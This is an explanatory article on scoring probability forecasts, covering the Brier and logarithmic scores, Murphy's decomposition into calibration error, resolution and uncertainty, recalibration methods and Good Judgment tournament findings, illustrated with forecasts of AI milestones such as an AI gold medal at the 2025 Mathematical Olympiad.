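# Separating what forecasters know from how confident they are, and judging forecasts of AI progress

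## What a forecasting record contains and what a score measures

Probability forecasters state how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and record the number so that someone can check it later. Meteorologists developed most of the methods for scoring such forecasts. Psychologists and intelligence analysts adopted them for political events, and people now use them for artificial intelligence, where a typical forecast concerns whether an AI system will pass some test by some date. People listen to forecasters who have done well over many questions. However, a forecaster's score combines the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones with the ability to choose probabilities that match how often the events happen, and a forecaster can have one without the other.

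### One question about AI, from wording to settlement

Manifold is a website where people trade on future events with play money. One of its questions, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, was about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. The AI had to reach a gold-medal score within the time limits for human contestants, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. The AI could not use the internet or see the problems beforehand, and medals on papers from 2024 or earlier did not count. The price, which traders read as a probability, was 52% when the trading volume was about 150,000 units of play money and 43% when it had reached 290,000.

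That July, Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental model that had solved the same five of the six problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for gold. The mathematics entry in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a companion question about several olympiads, settled YES. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* settled NO on 29 July because it also required that some people outside the laboratory be able to use the model by the time the problems came out.

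A forecaster on such a site is therefore predicting a ruling as well as an event. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders disagreed over whether a model would count if it solved the 2024 paper later, without having seen it. Real-money markets have the same problem. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a log of trading on the market Polymarket, lists a contract whose settlement depended on two named prize competitions. The last buyers of "No" on that contract paid 99.9 cents for a share worth at most a dollar. In June 2026 a London student lost $35,000 on a Polymarket contract about whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy had sold some, but Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* recounts how Polymarket then issued a note that the news had come out a day too late. Such losses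 are little evidence of how much anyone knows about the subject.

### What tournaments and markets record

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same list of questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began one such tournament in 2011. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 settled questions over three years for one team, the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters gave a probability to every possible answer and could revise it as often as they liked. Each forecast stood until its author changed it or the question closed, and the organisers scored the standing forecast for every day. One person's record on one question is a dated series of probabilities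 followed by an outcome. Superforecasters are people whom organisers picked out for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the title doesn't imply expertise in AI.

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Its log records the trader, the side, the number of shares, the price and the time, but not the probability each trader would give. Buying "Yes" at 43 cents shows only that the trader thinks the chance is above 43%, and perhaps not even that if they plan to sell tomorrow. The market's own probability also has to be calculated from prices. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, one range of values for the AI company had a probability of 65.5% while "Yes" cost 68.3 cents and "No" cost 37.3. Buying "No" at 37.3 is equivalent to selling "Yes" at 62.7, and 65.5 is the midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3.

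Forecasters answer some questions with a date instead of a probability. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about the programming olympiad. The community's estimate was 28 November 2025, and Metaculus settled the question at 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. The two standard scores below are for events that either happen or do not, so forecasts of dates need different scores.

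### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 80% that an AI wins gold scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scale runs to 2 and the same forecast would score 0.08 or 1.28. Scores on that scale need halving before they are compared with the ones here.

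Moore and colleagues cite an average score of 0.13 for meteorologists forecasting the next day's rain. In *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), 38 students and academics forecast 20 college basketball games and averaged 0.2527, slightly worse than if they had all answered 50% every time.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way. Lower scores are better under this definition, but Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower as better.

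The Brier and logarithmic scores treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen gets 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.61 on the logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score doubles to 9.21, and at 100% it is infinite. Yates preferred the Brier score because one mistaken certainty would outweigh everything else in a record under the logarithmic score. Someone who cares about rare disasters may prefer the logarithmic score because it separates a stated risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, and the two call for very different precautions.

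Both scores share a property that makes them usable at all. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The Brier score they should expect, by their own lights, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the squared term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If a forecaster's belief is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting either 100% or 60% raises it to 0.20. A score is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery list both the Brier and the logarithmic score as strictly proper.

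Plausible alternatives fail the test, such as scoring the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. The same forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.32 from an honest 80% but only 0.20 from a false 100%, and would learn to exaggerate. Brier had this sort of gaming in mind when he wrote that, under his score, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

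A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report the probability they believe, but it doesn't ensure that their beliefs are well calibrated. A forecaster who believes an event is 95% likely will report 95%, whether such events happen 95% of the time or 60%.

### Calibration, discrimination, overconfidence and directional bias

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to those that won't. Moore and colleagues give the classic example of calibration without discrimination: in a city where it rains every other day, a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50% each morning. The forecasts match the frequency of rain exactly, but they don't help anyone decide which days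 to carry an umbrella.

Forecasters are overconfident when their probabilities are further from the base rate (the share of events that happen) than the outcomes justify, and directionally biased when their probabilities are systematically too high or too low. The simplest measure of directional bias, which Yates uses, is the average forecast minus the base rate. His basketball forecasters put the home team's chances about 14 percentage points too low on average. Overconfidence and directional bias are both failures of calibration, as is staying too close to the base rate.

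Four invented forecasters show that these faults can occur separately. Each answers 100 questions about AI milestones, 50 of which resolve yes. Each uses only two probabilities, the higher on 50 questions and the lower on the other 50.

| Forecaster | Higher forecast, and events that happened | Lower forecast, and events that happened | Brier score | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80%; 40 of 50 | 20%; 10 of 50 | 0.160 | None of the three |
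| Ben | 76%; 38 of 50 | 24%; 12 of 50 | 0.182 | Weaker discrimination |
| Cleo | 95%; 40 of 50 | 5%; 10 of 50 | 0.183 | Overconfidence |
| Dev | 65%; 40 of 50 | 5%; 10 of 50 | 0.183 | Directional bias |

Ben's probabilities match his observed frequencies perfectly, but he sorts the questions slightly less well than Ana does. Cleo sorts them exactly as Ana does, and her average forecast equals the base rate of 50%, but her forecasts are too extreme. Her score on the first group is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825, and her score on the second group is the same. Dev also sorts like Ana, and the 60-point gap between his two forecasts matches the outcomes, but both forecasts are 15 points too low. As a result, his 65% looks underconfident and his 5% looks overconfident when each is taken alone. Ben, Cleo and Dev would tie on a leaderboard that rounds scores to two decimals.

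*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers had been calling overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five quiz answers right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she believes she came top when half the class beat her, she has overrated her rank. People who give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, but whose ranges contain it less than half the time, are too certain of what they believe. Here, overconfidence means only excess certainty about events. Moore and Healy point out that on a single two-option question this is hard to tell from overestimating one's own performance. It is easier to tell from overrating one's rank. The tournament forecasters whom Moore and colleagues studied were slightly too sure of their predictions (65.4% confident on average, and right 63.3% of the time), yet they underrated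 their rank. When they placed themselves in fifths by expertise, they averaged 2.44, where an accurate group would average 3.

### Lack of knowledge or excess boldness

The question about the mathematics olympiad goes back to a bet between two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* worked from probabilities of 8% and 16% for an AI gold by the end of 2025. A YES resolution gives those forecasts Brier scores of 0.85 and 0.71, which are both very poor. But one question can't show whether a forecaster who scores badly on AI lacked knowledge or stated what they knew too boldly, because events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen.

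Asking forecasters how much they know doesn't help much either. In Yates's study, the correlation between how well people said they knew the teams and how well they scored was −0.007. The same people gave forecasts closer to 50% when they felt ignorant, so a forecast of 50% could mean they had evenly balanced evidence or none. The answer has to come from the pattern of forecasts and outcomes over many questions.

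Separating knowledge from confidence is useful because problems with each have different remedies. Anyone who knows Cleo's record can read her 95% as 80% and her 5% as 20%, and will then have forecasts as good as Ana's without Cleo learning anything new. Adding 15 percentage points to Dev's forecasts makes them as good as Ana's too. No such adjustment would improve Ben's forecasts, because his probabilities already match how often the events happen. A company or ministry planning around AI could keep using Cleo's forecasts after adjusting them, but to improve on Ben's it would need a forecaster with better evidence.

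Brier had already suggested that a forecaster adjust his scale in this way. In a set of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only half the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more. Yates gives the extreme example of a stock analyst whose shares always rise when he gives them a 20% chance of rising and never when he gives them 70%. A client could make a lot of money by doing the reverse of what the analyst's probabilities suggest.

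Training studies tend to support the same conclusion. Yates reports that when Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people detailed feedback on general-knowledge questions, their calibration improved but their discrimination stayed about the same. The participants were apparently told little about how to interpret their discrimination scores, so the experiment did not fairly test whether people can learn to discriminate better. Yates thought that feedback alone would not improve discrimination, and that forecasters would have to find different information or use what they had differently.

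## Splitting a score into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way of dividing up a Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For any set of settled questions,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty term.

Calibration error worsens a forecaster's score when the stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen. Resolution improves the score when the forecaster gives different probabilities to groups of events that happen at different rates. The uncertainty term depends only on the share of events that happened, so it is the same for everyone who answered the same questions.

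Murphy called the calibration error "reliability", although it is low for a reliable forecaster. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls it "miscalibration" and calls resolution "discrimination ability".

### Deriving the identity

Murphy's proof was long and partly geometrical. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* and Prati and Johari's *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) give much shorter proofs. The derivation below needs only school algebra.

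Start by grouping together all the questions to which a forecaster gave the same probability. Take one group, where the stated probability was p and a share f of the events happened. Each event that happened scores (1 − p)² and each one that didn't scores p², so the group's average score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p²
= (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the same algebra used to show why honest reporting gives the best expected Brier score, with the observed frequency f in place of the forecaster's belief. The squared gap (p − f)² is the part of the group's score that comes from the stated probability p differing from f. The remainder, f(1 − f), is the score the group would have had if the forecaster had stated f. It is zero if all or none of the events happened and highest, at 0.25, if half of them did.

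Now average over the groups, giving each a weight w equal to its share of all the questions:

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² + Σ w f(1 − f).

The sum Σ w(p − f)² is the calibration error. A forecaster can bring the other sum, Σ w f(1 − f), down to zero by never giving the same probability to an event that happens and an event that doesn't. According to Yates, the meteorologist Frederick Sanders had split the score into these two sums in 1963. But the second sum also depends on the base rate b, which the forecaster can't control. Murphy separated the base rate's effect from the forecaster's.

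Every question belongs to exactly one group, so the weighted average of the group frequencies, Σ w f, must equal b. The variance of the frequencies around b is therefore

Σ w(f − b)² = Σ w f² − b².

Using this to replace Σ w f² gives

Σ w f(1 − f) = b − Σ w f²
= b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)².

Putting the pieces together,

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The identity is exact if each group contains only identical forecasts. With real records, analysts often have to put forecasts of 71% and 74% in the same group, and small groups make the terms unreliable. As Prati and Johari point out, if every forecast is different, each group contains only one question, and the formula gives the forecaster the highest possible resolution regardless of what they knew.

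### Twenty questions with a score of 0.25

Suppose Eva answers 20 questions, and 10 of the events happen. She says 90% on ten questions, where seven of the events happen, and 10% on the other ten, where three happen. Then

calibration error = ½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04
resolution = ½(0.7 − 0.5)² + ½(0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04
uncertainty term = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
Brier score = 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25.

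Scoring the questions one by one gives the same answer. Eva favored the correct outcome on 14 questions, which score 0.01 each, and the wrong outcome on six, which score 0.81 each. The scores total 5.00, and dividing by 20 questions gives 0.25.

Someone who says 50% on every question also scores 0.25, with no calibration error and no resolution. Unlike this person, Eva has shown some knowledge, because events in her upper group happened more than twice as often as events in her lower group. A leaderboard would rank the two equally because Eva's overconfidence raised her score by exactly as much as her knowledge lowered it.

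*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) defines a forecast as useful if its score is lower than the uncertainty term, which means resolution must exceed calibration error. Eva falls just short of that standard. It suits a client who takes her numbers at face value, but it is too strict for one who has her record and can read her 90% as 70%.

Siegert shows that each term can also be read as the difference between two forecasts' scores. Eva's forecasts score 0.25. Correcting them, by replacing each probability with the frequency in its group, 70% or 30%, improves the score to 0.21. Forecasting the base rate of 50% for every question scores 0.25. Calibration error is the score of Eva's own forecasts minus the score of the corrected ones, and resolution is the score of the base rate minus the score of the corrected forecasts. The corrected forecasts and the base rate are both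 calculated from the outcomes, so nobody could have issued them beforehand.

The main argument for treating resolution as a measure of knowledge is that a statistical correction can repair calibration but not resolution. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert make this point, and the earlier example of Cleo and Ben illustrates it. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) describes resolution as the information content of a forecast and good calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes.

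The split has produced sensible answers in fields with long records. Yates reports that Sanders reviewed years of weather forecasts and found that calibration error was much the smaller part of the score. Forecasts for four days ahead were worse than forecasts for the next day mainly because their resolution was lower. Pohle found something similar in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions of inflation and growth. Their predictions for the next quarter were far worse than their estimates for the current one. He attributed the drop to lower resolution and found no sign of miscalibration.

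Those economists still clearly beat simple statistical models that extrapolate from past values, so Pohle took their low resolution as a hint that the problem was hard. Low resolution on questions about next year's AI models could mean either that a forecaster missed the available evidence or that there was little to find. Comparing several forecasters on the same questions helps distinguish these explanations.

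### Yates's covariance version

Yates divides the score without forming groups at all. Expanding the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes gives

Brier score = outcome variance + forecast variance + (average forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance.

The outcome variance is Murphy's uncertainty term. The covariance measures whether forecasts tend to be higher for events that happen. For each question, the forecast minus the average forecast is multiplied by the outcome minus the base rate, and the covariance is the average of these products.

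Eva's outcome variance is 0.25. Each of her forecasts is 40 points from her average of 50%, so her forecast variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Her average forecast equals the base rate, so she has no directional bias. The 14 questions on which she leaned the right way contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 each to the covariance and the other six contribute −0.2 each, for an average of 0.08 over the 20 questions. Subtracting twice the covariance gives a score of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0 − 0.16 = 0.25, as before.

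Yates's version shows more clearly why Eva's bold forecasts worsened her score so much. If she moves all her forecasts further from 50%, the covariance grows in proportion to the distance, but the forecast variance grows with the square of the distance. At 70% and 30%, the covariance and the variance would both be 0.04, and she would score 0.21. At 90% and 10%, the extra variance cancels the whole gain over forecasting 50% every time.

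For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the forecast variance equals the covariance. Eva's variance is twice her covariance, so her forecasts are too spread out. A timid forecaster might say 70% on ten questions where nine events happen and 30% on ten where one happens. His calibration error is 0.04, the same as Eva's, because his probabilities also miss the frequencies by 20 points. But his forecast variance is 0.04 and his covariance is 0.08, so he should spread his forecasts out more. Murphy's calibration error is a sum of squares, so an analyst would have to go back to the groups to find out which of the two mistakes a forecaster made.

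Murphy's calibration error also includes directional bias without showing it separately. The overconfident Cleo and the biased Dev, two of the forecasters invented earlier, had the same Brier score. The table gives both sets of components for them and for the two forecasters who scored 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Forecast variance | Squared bias | Covariance |
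|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.2500 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.1350 |
| Dev | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 |

Cleo and Dev have identical values for Murphy's terms. In Yates's decomposition, Dev's forecast variance equals his covariance, so his forecasts are spread correctly and his squared bias is his whole calibration error. Cleo's forecasts have no bias but too much variance.

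The basketball forecasts that Yates collected show the same components in real people. The home team won 13 of the 20 games, so forecasting 65% every time would have scored 0.2275, and only nine of the 38 participants did better. The best and worst participants both varied their forecasts widely. The best scored 0.176, with forecasts that averaged 28 percentage points higher for home teams that won than for home teams that lost. The worst scored 0.369, with forecasts that averaged 7.5 points lower for the winners. A participant near the middle of the ranking separated winners from losers by less than three points, but scored 0.243 because their forecasts rarely left a narrow range.

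Yates also divides the forecast variance into a necessary part and an excess. The necessary part is the smallest variance that would produce the observed gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for those that didn't. In the basketball study, the actual variance was ten to eleven times the necessary one. He suggests reading the excess as a forecaster's response to things unrelated to the outcome. This is too severe, because the excess is zero only for someone who gives one probability to every event that happens and one to every event that doesn't. If Eva corrected her forecasts to 70% and 30%, her variance would be 0.04 and the necessary part only 0.0064, even though both forecasts would match the observed frequencies.

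### Bröcker's extension to every proper score

In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way as the squared-error score in Murphy's identity. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had derived the two-outcome case in 1982, and Bröcker's proof also covers questions with several possible answers.

The general version uses two quantities. The entropy e(f) is the average score of a forecaster who states the frequency f exactly. The divergence d(p, f) is the additional penalty, on average, for stating p when the frequency is f. Under the Brier score, these are f(1 − f) and (p − f)². For any strictly proper score,

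average score = Σ w d(p, f) − Σ w d(b, f) + e(b),

where the three terms are again calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. A strictly proper score makes the divergence positive whenever p differs from f, so neither calibration error nor resolution can be negative.

For the logarithmic score,

e(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)
d(p, f) = f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − f)/(1 − p)].

Under the logarithmic score, Eva's calibration error is 0.154, her resolution is 0.082 and the uncertainty term is 0.693. Her total score is 0.765, which is worse than the 0.693 she would have got by saying 50% every time. The forecasts and outcomes haven't changed, but this score penalizes her six confident mistakes more heavily. Whether overconfidence outweighs knowledge therefore depends partly on the choice of score. If Eva had said 100% and 0% instead, her resolution would still have been 0.082, but her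 calibration error would have been infinite.

Bröcker also uses the decomposition to compare a better-informed forecaster with a less-informed one. Suppose Finn copies Eva's answers over many questions but switches a random quarter of them between her upper and lower groups. Events in his upper group then happen 60% of the time and events in his lower group 40%, so his resolution under the Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.04 for Eva. Bröcker calls Eva's forecasts sufficient for Finn's, because anyone who has hers can reproduce the statistics of his by adding random errors. He proves that Finn's resolution can't exceed Eva's under any strictly proper score.

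Finn's overall score can still be better than Eva's. If he forecasts 60% and 40%, he has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.24, against Eva's 0.25. But everything he knows came from Eva, and he discarded part of it, so an employer who hired the person with the lower score would hire the less informed forecaster.

When neither of two forecasters could imitate the other, which one has the higher resolution may depend on the score used. Suppose there are 100 questions about AI milestones, half of which happen. Eva sorts them into two groups of 50, in which 70% and 30% of the milestones happen. Gita recognises 13 milestones that certainly won't happen but can't tell the other 87 apart, 50 of which happen. Under the Brier score, Eva's resolution is 0.040 and Gita's is 0.037. Under the logarithmic score, Eva's is 0.082 and Gita's is 0.100, because that score rewards justified certainty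 more. Bröcker thought it plausible that rankings of this kind would depend on the score.

### Where resolution and knowledge come apart

The formula for resolution uses the group frequencies and the base rate but not the forecaster's stated probabilities. Suppose Eva had sorted the questions as before but reversed the labels, saying 10% where 70% of the events happened and 90% where 30% did. Her resolution would still be 0.04, but her calibration error would be 0.6² = 0.36 and her score would be 0.57, more than twice as bad as saying 50% throughout. In the limiting case given by Prati and Johari, a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has a calibration error of 1 and the highest possible resolution.

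Yates observes that the labels needn't be numbers. A market analyst would have perfect resolution if she forecast only even tenths (0%, 20%, 40% and so on) for the days when shares rose and only odd tenths (10%, 30%, 50% and so on) for the days when they fell.

Like the stock analyst described earlier, a reversed forecaster is useful to clients who know the record but badly misleads those who don't. Yates's covariance is therefore worth reporting alongside resolution, because it keeps the sign. For the reversed Eva it is −0.08. Prati and Johari also describe a variant of Murphy's split in which corrections can never map a higher stated probability to a lower frequency. It gives the reversed Eva a resolution of zero and a calibration error of 0.32, which is closer to what most people would mean by saying she got things the wrong way round.

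A forecaster's knowledge also adds to resolution only if it changes the probabilities she states. Suppose she says 70% on 20 questions and 14 of the events happen. Privately, she thought ten of them very likely, of which nine happened, and the other ten even bets, of which five happened. Because she wrote 70% for all of them, her resolution is zero. Writing 90% and 50% would have given her a resolution of 0.04 and lowered her score from 0.21 to 0.17. She may have written 70% throughout because of the answer scale, a habit of rounding or caution, and we can't tell which from the record. Finer distinctions can also add calibration error, since each new probability may differ from how often the events given that probability happen. Pohle suggests that forecasters may often face such a trade-off between resolution and calibration.

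Some knowledge affects the calibration error rather than the resolution. Yates's example is predicting which personal loans will default. Suppose 5% of them do. A banker who says 5% for every borrower has no calibration error, and a layperson who says 50% for every borrower has a calibration error of 0.45² = 0.2025. Both have a resolution of zero, because neither distinguishes one borrower from another, but the banker knows more about loans. Yates therefore treats a large directional bias as a possible sign of ignorance about that class of events, though it may also be a habit of answering high or low. A forecaster who doesn't know how often AI laboratories meet their announced dates has the same gap in knowledge as the layperson, which shouldn't be mistaken for overconfidence.

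Resolution also depends on which questions the forecaster answered. It can't exceed the uncertainty term, which is small when the base rate is close to 0% or 100%. Yates compares two doctors who assess different sets of patients. The first scores 0.13 and the second 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, so that doctor would have done better by saying 10% for everyone, which would have scored 0.09. Among the second doctor's patients 45% had it, and saying 45% for everyone would have scored 0.2475, which is worse than the doctor's 0.23.

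Subtracting the uncertainty term corrects for the base rate but not for easy questions. Suppose Eva's list gains 20 questions with obvious answers, ten where the answer is certainly yes and ten where it is certainly no, and she forecasts 100% and 0% on them. Her resolution over all 40 questions rises from 0.04 to 0.145 and her Brier score halves to 0.125, though she knows no more about the original 20. Resolution figures are comparable only when they come from the same questions or from sets that are equally hard.

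Even on a fixed set of questions, resolution measures knowledge only relative to the base rate, which can be easy to beat. Siegert examined computer forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score designed for numerical forecasts. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when compared with the spread of temperatures over the whole period. But temperatures were rising, so the previous summer's temperature predicted the next one fairly well. When Siegert instead compared the forecasts with a simple rule based on the previous year, the resolution fell to 0.043 degrees. Scores on AI benchmarks also tend to rise from one year to the next. A forecaster who only extends the trend can look knowledgeable compared with a fixed base rate, so the trend is the fairer comparison.

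## Recalibration and ranking: estimating what is left once confidence is corrected

Eva, the forecaster with 20 questions and a score of 0.25, used only 90% and 10%, so her record shows how often events happened when she gave each probability. Most people use dozens of different probabilities, and use each too rarely to correct it separately. Analysts therefore fit a single curve to the whole record, use it to correct every forecast, and score the corrected forecasts. This score estimates how good the original forecasts would be for a client who knew how to interpret them.

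### Logistic recalibration

The usual curve works on odds instead of probabilities. A 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1, or p/(1 − p) in general, and the logit of p is the natural logarithm of those odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Logistic recalibration replaces each stated probability p with a corrected probability q, where

logit(q) = a + b logit(p).

The slope b shrinks or stretches the forecasts. A value below 1 means the forecaster was overconfident, and a value above 1 means they were underconfident. The intercept a moves every forecast in the same direction, so a positive a means the forecaster's probabilities were too low. Analysts usually choose the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on past forecasts, which is the same as a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling.

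For Eva, the curve has to turn 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%:

a + 2.197b = 0.847
a − 2.197b = −0.847.

The solution is a = 0 and b = 0.39, which lowers her Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, as in the last section. The curve also turns 80% into 63% and 99% into 85%, but she never used those probabilities, so these two corrections depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite logits, which no values of a and b can correct, so analysts have to move them to something like 1% or 99% first.

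The same procedure separates three of the forecasters who nearly tied in the first section. Ben stays at 0.182, while Cleo and Dev both improve from 0.183 to 0.160, which is Ana's score. Cleo's slope is 0.47 and her intercept is zero, as expected from pure overconfidence. Dev's only error was to state every probability 15 percentage points too low, but the best curve for him has an intercept of 0.90 and a slope of 0.78, so an analyst who looked only at the slope would call him overconfident. The slope is below 1 because the logistic curve treats directional bias as a constant shift in log odds, and 15 points is a much larger shift in log odds at 5% than at 65%.

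The intercept is also easy to misread. If only 10% of events happen, an overconfident forecaster with no directional bias needs forecasts pulled towards 10% rather than 50%, which requires a negative intercept. Looking at the whole corrected curve is safer than interpreting a and b separately.

### The area under the ROC curve

An analyst who wants to know only how well someone ranks events can skip the correction and use the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a forecaster who can't tell the two kinds of event apart and 1 for someone who always ranks them correctly.

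Ten of Eva's events happened and ten did not, which makes 100 pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't. In 49 pairs she gave 90% to the event that happened and 10% to the other. In nine pairs she did the reverse, and in the remaining 42 she gave both events the same probability. Counting each tie as half, the area is (49 + 21)/100 = 0.70.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. If a client acts whenever Eva says 90%, he catches 70% of the events that happen and acts needlessly on 30% of those that don't. The area under the lines joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph is also 0.70.

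If Eva had said 51% and 49%, or 99% and 1%, her area would still be 0.70, because only the order of the forecasts matters. If she had reversed her labels, it would have been 0.30, so the area, unlike Murphy's resolution, shows when a forecaster tends to rank events in the wrong order. Ana, Cleo and Dev each have an area of 0.80, and Ben has 0.76.

The area counts every pair equally, which isn't always what a client wants. Gita, who recognised 13 certain failures among 100 milestones, has an area of 0.63, below Eva's 0.70, although Gita's resolution under the logarithmic score was higher. Like resolution, the area rises when the list includes easy questions. Adding the 20 obvious ones to Eva's list raises her area to 0.925.

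### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression corrects forecasts without assuming a particular curve. It requires only that a higher stated probability never receive a lower corrected one. Among the corrections that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the best Brier score.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 20%, 60%, 70% and 90%, each on ten questions, and the events happen 20%, 70%, 50% and 80% of the time. Events given 60% happened more often than events given 70%, so isotonic regression merges those two groups. In the merged group, 12 of 20 events happened, so both forecasts are corrected to 60%. The corrected probabilities are therefore 20%, 60%, 60% and 80%. With more groups, the analyst keeps merging neighbours until the frequencies never fall as the forecast probability rises.

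The score then splits as before:

miscalibration = original score − corrected score = 0.210 − 0.200 = 0.010
discrimination = base-rate score − corrected score = 0.2475 − 0.200 = 0.0475.

Murphy's version gives 0.015 and 0.0525 for the same record. Both terms are larger because his formula treats the reversal at 60% and 70% as knowledge the forecaster had but mislabelled. With only ten questions in each group, the reversal is more likely due to chance.

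Merging also makes the method usable when every forecast is different, a case in which Murphy's formula would give anyone the highest possible resolution. But the method can still overstate what a forecaster knows. If someone guesses at random on two questions, one of which settles yes and the other no, the guesses fall in the right order half the time. Isotonic regression then corrects them to 100% and 0%, as if the guesser had known both answers. This overstatement shrinks with more questions, but it never quite reaches zero on the questions used to fit the correction.

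### Overconfidence in the Good Judgment tournament

Psychologists have long used a simpler measure of overconfidence, average confidence minus the share of answers that were right. Confidence here means the probability given to the outcome the forecaster thought most likely. Eva was 90% confident every time and right on 14 of 20 questions, so she was overconfident by 20 percentage points. The measure is easy to explain, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Dev was 65% confident on half of his questions and 95% confident on the other half, but he was right 80% of the time on both, so his measured overconfidence is zero.

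Moore and colleagues used this measure in their study of the Good Judgment Project. The intelligence agency that set the questions wanted difficult ones and tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave half of each group an hour of training beforehand. The training covered how often similar events had happened, averaging several opinions, simple statistical models, and the dangers of overconfidence and excess caution. The results leave out the superforecasters of the second and third years.

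| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training lowered forecasters' confidence by about 1.5 points and raised their accuracy by less than one point, so it mainly changed their confidence. The effect lasted the whole forecasting year. Teams were right about two points more often than people working alone, while their confidence rose by less than one point, which suggests that they mainly gained knowledge.

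Overconfidence across all forecasters was 2.1 points. Moore and colleagues cite an average of 9 points in a review of earlier studies, most of which did not involve forecasting, and 12 points among the political experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock had followed. Moore and colleagues could not say exactly why their own forecasters were so well calibrated. Even those who worked alone without training were better calibrated than people in earlier research, and forecasters with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than newcomers.

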